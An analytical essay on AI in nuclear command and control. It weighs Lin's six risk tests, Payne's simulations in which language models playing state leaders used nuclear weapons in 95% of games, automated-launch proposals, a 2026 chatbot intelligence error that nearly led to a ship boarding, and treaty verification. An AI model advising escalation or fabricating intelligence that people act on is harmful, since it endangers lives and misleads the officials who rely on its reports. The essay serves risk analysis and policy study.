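The experiment bears on AI because the list of options affected what participants chose even though they had explicit casualty estimates and nobody lied to them. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the study behind the article, also found that people opposed to nuclear weapons grew more accepting of their use as projected American troop deaths rose. Planning software could supply both the casualty projections and the list of options. Slovic and Lin therefore argue that making AI more accurate cannot by itself ensure that a leader gives mass suffering its proper weight. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects moving missile launchers, and a worried official supplies the alarming interpretation.

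This psychology is in some tension with Lin's own case for keeping humans involved. In his 2025 article, he wants people in the process because they can bring wisdom, compassion and mercy, yet his work with Slovic shows that compassion fades at the scale of a nuclear war. The two positions are consistent only if a person's presence is not enough on its own. Slovic and Lin reach much the same conclusion when they call for institutional guardrails to protect leaders from their worst impulses.

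### Language models in simulated crises

A machine would not obviously make the judgment better than a human. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of nuclear-armed states against one another in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered.

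Payne also included random accidents to represent miscommunication, unauthorized action or technical failure. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. The model was told this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents could only escalate a crisis, and that they began only after a game had reached the nuclear levels of Payne's scale. As the post's title indicates, accidents produced all-out nuclear war more often than the models' own choices did.

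The objection weakens conclusions about how far the models would escalate if left alone, since one accident could also provoke a deliberate reply. It doesn't account for why the models reached the nuclear levels, because no accidents happened below them. Still, 21 games with models that their makers have since surpassed are weak evidence about any system a government might use, and the games had no human leader to accept or refuse advice. The result does give a reason to worry about Lin's automated chain, because a leader whose only adviser leaned toward escalation would have no way to notice.

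P. W. Singer, a specialist on the future of war, argues in AI Frontiers that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon, because no government will delegate the launch decision to it. He worries instead about arms racing, miscalculation and the speed at which machines operate. Singer's view is close to Lin's, and the results of Payne's games do not contradict it, since the games test what models would do if they had the authority to launch, which Singer expects nobody to give them.

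### Whether anyone would hand over the decision

Lin makes a stronger claim than Singer when he writes that "no serious proposal has emerged" to entrust a computer with the decision to launch. In a 2019 War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier weapons were shrinking the time a president would have to respond, and that the United States might need an AI-based system to detect an attack, decide on the response and direct its forces, using responses chosen in advance. The title alludes to a Soviet system designed to make retaliation possible after the country's leaders had died, though it is generally believed to have kept a small crew of officers in the chain.

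Lin could reply that no government adopted the idea, or that a president who chooses the responses beforehand has already made the decision. But the second reply overlooks that software would still determine whether an attack had come, and that judgment nearly went wrong in 1979 and 1983. "No serious proposal" is too strong, because Lowther and McGiffin wrote as specialists in nuclear deterrence and gave a strategic reason for their proposal. It would be accurate to write that no nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted such a proposal.

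In a 2026 War on the Rocks article, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz worry about a different motive, that a state such as Russia could automate nuclear launch to make its threats more effective. A nuclear threat is often hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation, which gives the leader who made it a strong reason to back down. If a machine will launch once an adversary crosses a line, the leader can no longer back down, and the adversary has to take the threat more seriously. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public, using an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, and found that automation could make a threat more credible. But the participants were reacting to a hypothetical scenario, and their responses are weak evidence that a government would accept the risk of an accidental war.

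The argument does expose a gap in Singer's reasoning. Leaders normally want to keep control of their weapons, but in a confrontation they may benefit from appearing to have given it up. Even the narrow Biden-Xi statement would rule out that tactic for the United States and China. Russia, the state that Schwartz and Horowitz single out, is not a party to it. Russia told the 2026 review conference that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, but did not specify at which step.

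## Which uses Lin would allow, and who can enforce restraint

A government that wants more than a promise of human control still has to decide which programs to let into its nuclear enterprise. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin offers six tests for that decision. He considers a use of AI less risky if it meets one or more of them:

1. The stakes are low, so people can gain experience while mistakes are cheap.
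2. Companies already do something similar, which gives the military experience and measures of success to build on.
3. People have time to review the output. Software that selects targets before a war passes, while software that selects them in real time does not.
4. Someone can check the output against ground truth. This is easier for questions of fact than for questions of intent.
5. Operators can switch the AI off and still do the job competently.
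6. Some mechanism can limit the worst failure. It has to work independently of the AI, and the dangerous conditions have to be few and easy to recognize.

For the last test, Lin imagines an AI that launches a missile by accident. He says such a system would be less dangerous if operators could disable the missile after launch, but he doesn't suggest that anyone build one.

### A missile part and a president's options

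Predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part will fail so that crews can replace it just before, passes all six tests. A wrong prediction usually wastes a part or puts one missile out of service for a while. Airlines do similar maintenance. Technicians have days to consider a prediction and can examine the part they remove. If the software breaks down, they can go back to replacing parts on a fixed schedule, and routine inspections will catch some of what the software missed. The main danger is that one flawed program could overlook the same defect in every missile of a type, which is a good reason to continue the inspections.

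Software that recommends courses of action in a crisis fails almost every test. Bad advice could lead to a nuclear war, and the president may have only minutes to consider it. Nobody can verify the advice, because whether it is right depends partly on what the adversary intends and the president can try only one option. Lin also thinks leaders could not readily separate the AI from the rest of the process or limit the worst result. His answer on the commercial test is "Yes, but", presumably because companies use AI to compare options but never face a decision like this one.

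### Why the tests don't add up to a score

Lin calls the six tests incommensurate, meaning they measure different things and have no common unit. He wants policymakers to consider an application's results on all six together. But he also writes that the more tests an application passes, the more likely it is to make sense, which is close to counting passes.

A simple formula, which is not Lin's, shows why a total can mislead:

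expected harm = chance that the AI errs × chance that nobody catches the error in time × harm that remains

Commercial experience mainly affects the first factor. Time, ground truth and separability affect the second, and low stakes and a way to limit failure affect the third. An unchecked maintenance program could err one time in ten and still waste only spare parts. Suppose a warning program errs once in 1,000 uses, people catch 99% of the errors, and each remaining error starts a war that kills 100 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths per use. The warning program would pass more tests than the maintenance program but be far more dangerous. Lin is right to refuse a single score, but his advice to favor applications that pass more tests is the weaker part of his method.

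### Lin's draft table

In the Pugwash slides, Lin applies the tests to the five functions of NC2. He labels the result a "strawman", a first attempt for others to criticize. The number he puts above each function appears to be a rough count of the tests it passes, with qualified answers counting for about half.

| Test | Force management | Situation monitoring | Planning | Decision-making | Force direction |
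|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Commercial counterpart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but | Yes |
| Time for human review | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Checkable against ground truth | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Separable from the rest of the system | Yes | Depends | Sometimes | No | No |
| Worst failure can be limited | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | No |
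| Lin's number | 6 | about 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Of the answers for situation monitoring, the hardest to accept is that people have time to review the output. An analyst who follows the readiness of an adversary's submarines over several weeks has that time, but this function also includes the officer who has a few minutes to assess a missile warning. "Usually" is also too generous an answer on ground truth for a missile warning. In his slides, Lin accepts an output that people can check "in principle if not in practice", and events will always show whether a warning was true, but too late for a state that launches on warning. If early warning had its own column, both answers would be no and its number would fall to about 2, the same as for force direction. Lin's case-by-case method is sound, but the five functions are too broad to serve as the cases.

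Every function in the table passes the commercial test at least partly, so the test does little to distinguish them. It will probably distinguish them even less as companies sell general-purpose models for almost any kind of office work.

Other specialists have used similar criteria and reached different answers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a workshop on these uses with 30 people from the nuclear and AI policy community. They agreed with Lin that AI is most beneficial where stakes are low, measures of success are clear, real data are available and people can oversee it. But they put early warning among the low-stakes uses and planning among the riskier ones, the reverse of Lin's answers. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI, because the participants had in mind older, rule-based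 programs that merge warning data. They seem closer to the truth on planning, because a president under attack chooses from options that planners prepared long before, and Lin's own later experiment with Slovic found that the options on offer affect which strikes people will support.

### Vetting the people with access

Lin also argues that AI could strengthen human control. His main example is the Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program, which certifies people who work with nuclear weapons or their command systems. Reasons for losing certification include debts, crimes, drug or alcohol problems, mental disorders and security violations. The program requires officials to evaluate people continuously, and Lin proposes that AI sort through new information as it arrives and flag items of concern for a person to review.

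Most of the flags would probably be wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of 10,000 certified people are unfit, and that the software flags 90% of the unfit and 5% of everyone else. It would produce 9 correct flags and about 500 mistaken ones. That ratio would be intolerable in a warning center, but here the reviewers have days or weeks and can clear most people by checking a record or holding an interview.

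Still, six yeses for force management seem generous when the task is vetting people. Missing a dangerous person is a high-stakes error, and judging reliability partly means judging character and intent, which Lin considers risky for AI to do. People might also hide a drinking problem if they thought software was monitoring them for it. The proposal remains reasonable because a person reviews each flag and the rule requiring two people to act limits what one person could do alone.

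Lin's other example, authentication, is a better fit. Software compares a pattern, such as the way someone walks, with a stored record of the person he claims to be. Each match is either right or wrong, so engineers can measure the error rate directly. The system would need a backup, such as a guard with a list of names, so that a software fault didn't lock out a crew with a legitimate reason to enter.

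### Failures that start outside nuclear command

The checklist covers uses of AI "in a nuclear weapons context", but Lin says that NC2 cannot be isolated from AI failures elsewhere. In his slides, he mentions AI in conventional forces, missile defense, commercial satellites, and the power and communications networks that nuclear forces need. He illustrates this with an example about anti-satellite weapons.

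In February 2008 the US Navy destroyed a satellite with an SM-3, an interceptor designed for missile defense. Lin notes that the Navy changed software and added instruments but did not modify the missile. Ships fire the SM-3 through Aegis, a highly automated combat system to which its maker, Lockheed Martin, is adding AI. The United States has made no political commitment to keep a human in the loop for anti-satellite operations. Lin finds it easy to imagine China's early-warning satellites detecting an AI-driven SM-3 launch and China taking it for an attack on its satellites.

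Several things would have to go wrong before this led to nuclear use, and Lin does not estimate how likely they are. But the example shows a limit of the six tests, which are mostly about catching and containing the AI's errors. Aegis could work as designed against a real incoming missile, and the danger would come from how Chinese officers understood the launch. A checklist would need another test that asks what an adversary would see and might conclude.

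In the spring of 2026, in a case outside nuclear command, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report about its cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Schuler (2026) summarizes what happened in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. During the war with Iran, an analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on public sources and classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up the result in the military's usual intelligence format, which apparently made it look like ordinary analysis. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

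CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not comment. One anonymous source said the report "almost started a war", which is a judgment about how China would have responded. A boarding would have been a serious incident between two nuclear powers, but several steps short of a nuclear exchange.

A checklist limited to nuclear systems would not have covered this use, because the analyst worked for Special Operations Command and was writing about a cargo ship. More troubling, the use might have passed Lin's tests if someone had applied them. Drafting a report looks like low-stakes work, and companies use chatbots for it every day. Officials had time to review the report and could compare it with the original intelligence. The analyst could have written it without AI, and commanders could and did call off the boarding. The tests establish that people can check an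 output but do not ensure that anyone does so before others act on it. Biddle similarly stresses that the error happened under direct human supervision.

The incident also gives Lin some support, since time for review and access to the underlying facts stopped the operation, though very late. According to Schuler, CNN found that military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Lin observes in his slides that AI often needs to be managed at the policy level but is more likely to enter through individual programs. In this case it entered at an even lower level, through one analyst's work.

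### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, agree with Lin that a promise of human control is not enough. They propose that governments instead set a maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch, for example 1 in 10 million per year, and design their whole command system to stay below it. Their model is the regulation of nuclear power in the United States, where regulators once relied mainly on prescribing safety features. After a 1975 study showed how to estimate the probability of reactor accidents, regulators gradually added targets for results, and by 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

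Analysts would estimate the launch risk with an event tree, a diagram that starts from one fault and branches at each safeguard that might stop it. In one of Saltini and Pan's examples, an AI hallucinates data about a threat. Backup systems may correct the data, and if they fail, human operators may catch the error by checking the original source. The risk is then

annual risk = faults per year × P(backup fails) × P(operators fail, given that the backup failed) × P(leader launches, given both failures)

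In an invented example, one such fault occurs each year and each of the three later steps has a 1% chance of failing. The annual risk is then 1 in a million, ten times the ceiling. If the operators rely on the same merged data as the backup and so miss half of the errors that get past the backup, the risk rises to 1 in 20,000. Analysts would also have to add the risks from every other kind of fault.

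This approach has two advantages over Lin's checklist. It puts different safeguards on a common scale, and a tree can begin outside nuclear command, for instance with a false intelligence report, if someone thinks to include it. But the probabilities are hard to estimate. Reactor engineers have long records of how pumps and valves fail, but there are few records of how presidents act under apparent attack, and a rate of 1 in 10 million is too low to confirm by observation. Saltini and Pan admit that the method handles human and organizational factors poorly. They also accept that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or unacceptable even at its lowest achievable level. The method is therefore more convincing for finding weak safeguards than for certifying that a system is safe.

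The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* gives American offices the job of enforcing the rules, which neither Lin nor Saltini and Pan do. It proposes that the Pentagon's policy offices, Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration write a common framework for assessing AI in NC3 and warhead maintenance. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would carry it out. They would test how often a model generates false information, attack it to find security flaws, and observe how operators use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. DARPA and the digital office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates weapons decisions between the Pentagon and the Department of Energy.

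The tests on tired operators would measure whether people actually catch errors, which is evidence that Lin's checklist lacks. The proposal would also fill a gap, since participants in the federation's workshop knew of no agreed American guidance for judging AI in NC3. But the framework would not have reached the analyst at Special Operations Command, and it would leave enforcement inside a department that aims, under its January 2026 strategy, to adopt AI faster. Workshop participants also asked whether a change without AI could bring the same benefit at lower risk, a useful question missing from Lin's six tests. For example, a change of doctrine could give a president more time to decide.

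### Why Lin expects no treaty on military AI

A government can adopt any of these measures alone, but they would do nothing about an adversary's AI. Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to agree on numerical safety goals, partly because rules about specific technologies would be very hard to verify. A numerical goal seems no easier to verify, since neither country would show the other enough of its command system to test the estimate. Lin doubts that states can verify any limit on military AI. His argument runs as follows:

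1. Each state fears that its adversaries will use AI to improve a first strike, so all of them would have to accept limits.
2. Limits would mean giving up useful military and civilian capabilities, which a state will not do unless it can check that the others comply.
3. Nuclear arms control worked because states could generally see what they were limiting. Satellites could observe silos, submarines under construction and missile tests.
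4. Civilian concerns drive most AI development, and it happens indoors, where satellites cannot see it.
5. Inspectors on site would learn little, because they would have to see the code actually running on a computer, and a determined state could disguise its purpose.

Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in NC2, "let alone for any military purpose", would be fundamentally unverifiable. He adds in the slides that Russia and Western countries have very different ideas of what counts as AI.

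Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, support much of this. They argue that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm, and that AI has no equivalent. But one of their examples weakens Lin's claim that states could see what they limited. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside. Verification was possible because experts developed new equipment to distinguish the missiles by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to try to develop verification tools for military AI, including ways to monitor computing power.

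The most detailed reply to Lin comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Lin cites an earlier paper by Baker on this subject. Under the 2025 proposal, a state would declare what its large AI data centers have run. Trusted computers would then repeat samples of that work and compare the results, without revealing the code to the inspectors. Sensors that measure power use, or devices that intercept data passing between chips, would help show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing. Security features in the chips could keep their own records. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies would help find undeclared data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers similar methods on the assumption that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat them.

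If these methods worked, Lin would be wrong that inspections offer little and that no limit on military AI is verifiable, but they do not work yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, though whistleblower programs and interviews need less preparation. Their proposals cover activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, but they acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military purposes. A program that classifies the heat signatures of missiles could well be small, and a large commercial model that served a few dozen officers in a command center would also use little computing. The chip features and data taps might eventually cover small uses of large models, but only on chips that inspectors know about. Lin's conclusion holds for NC2, where it matters most to his argument,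 but is too sweeping for military AI in general.

It may also be too sweeping for his own example of AI that tracks submarines. Such a system would need sensors in or above the oceans, and an adversary might notice those even if it learns nothing about the software.

### What states could still agree on

Lin thinks governments can share their concerns, educate one another about the technology, and commit in principle to keeping humans in charge. None of this requires inspections. These steps would mostly improve understanding between officials, since a state could break such a commitment without anyone finding out.

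Lin's more original suggestion is to limit not the AI but the weapons that shorten decision time. He lists bans on anti-satellite weapons, on weapons that strike the ground from space, and on submarine missiles that fly depressed trajectories, which are lower and faster. With more warning time, leaders would feel less pressure to hand part of the assessment to software. Other states can also see much of what these bans would cover without having to inspect code, because radars and satellites can observe a missile's flight path or the destruction of a satellite.

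If new software can turn a missile-defense interceptor such as the SM-3 into an anti-satellite weapon, other states could verify a ban on tests against satellites but not a ban on the ability to attack them. A test ban would still be worth having, because a state would trust an untested weapon less. The larger obstacle is political. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, and the limits Lin proposes would require the same governments to negotiate again.
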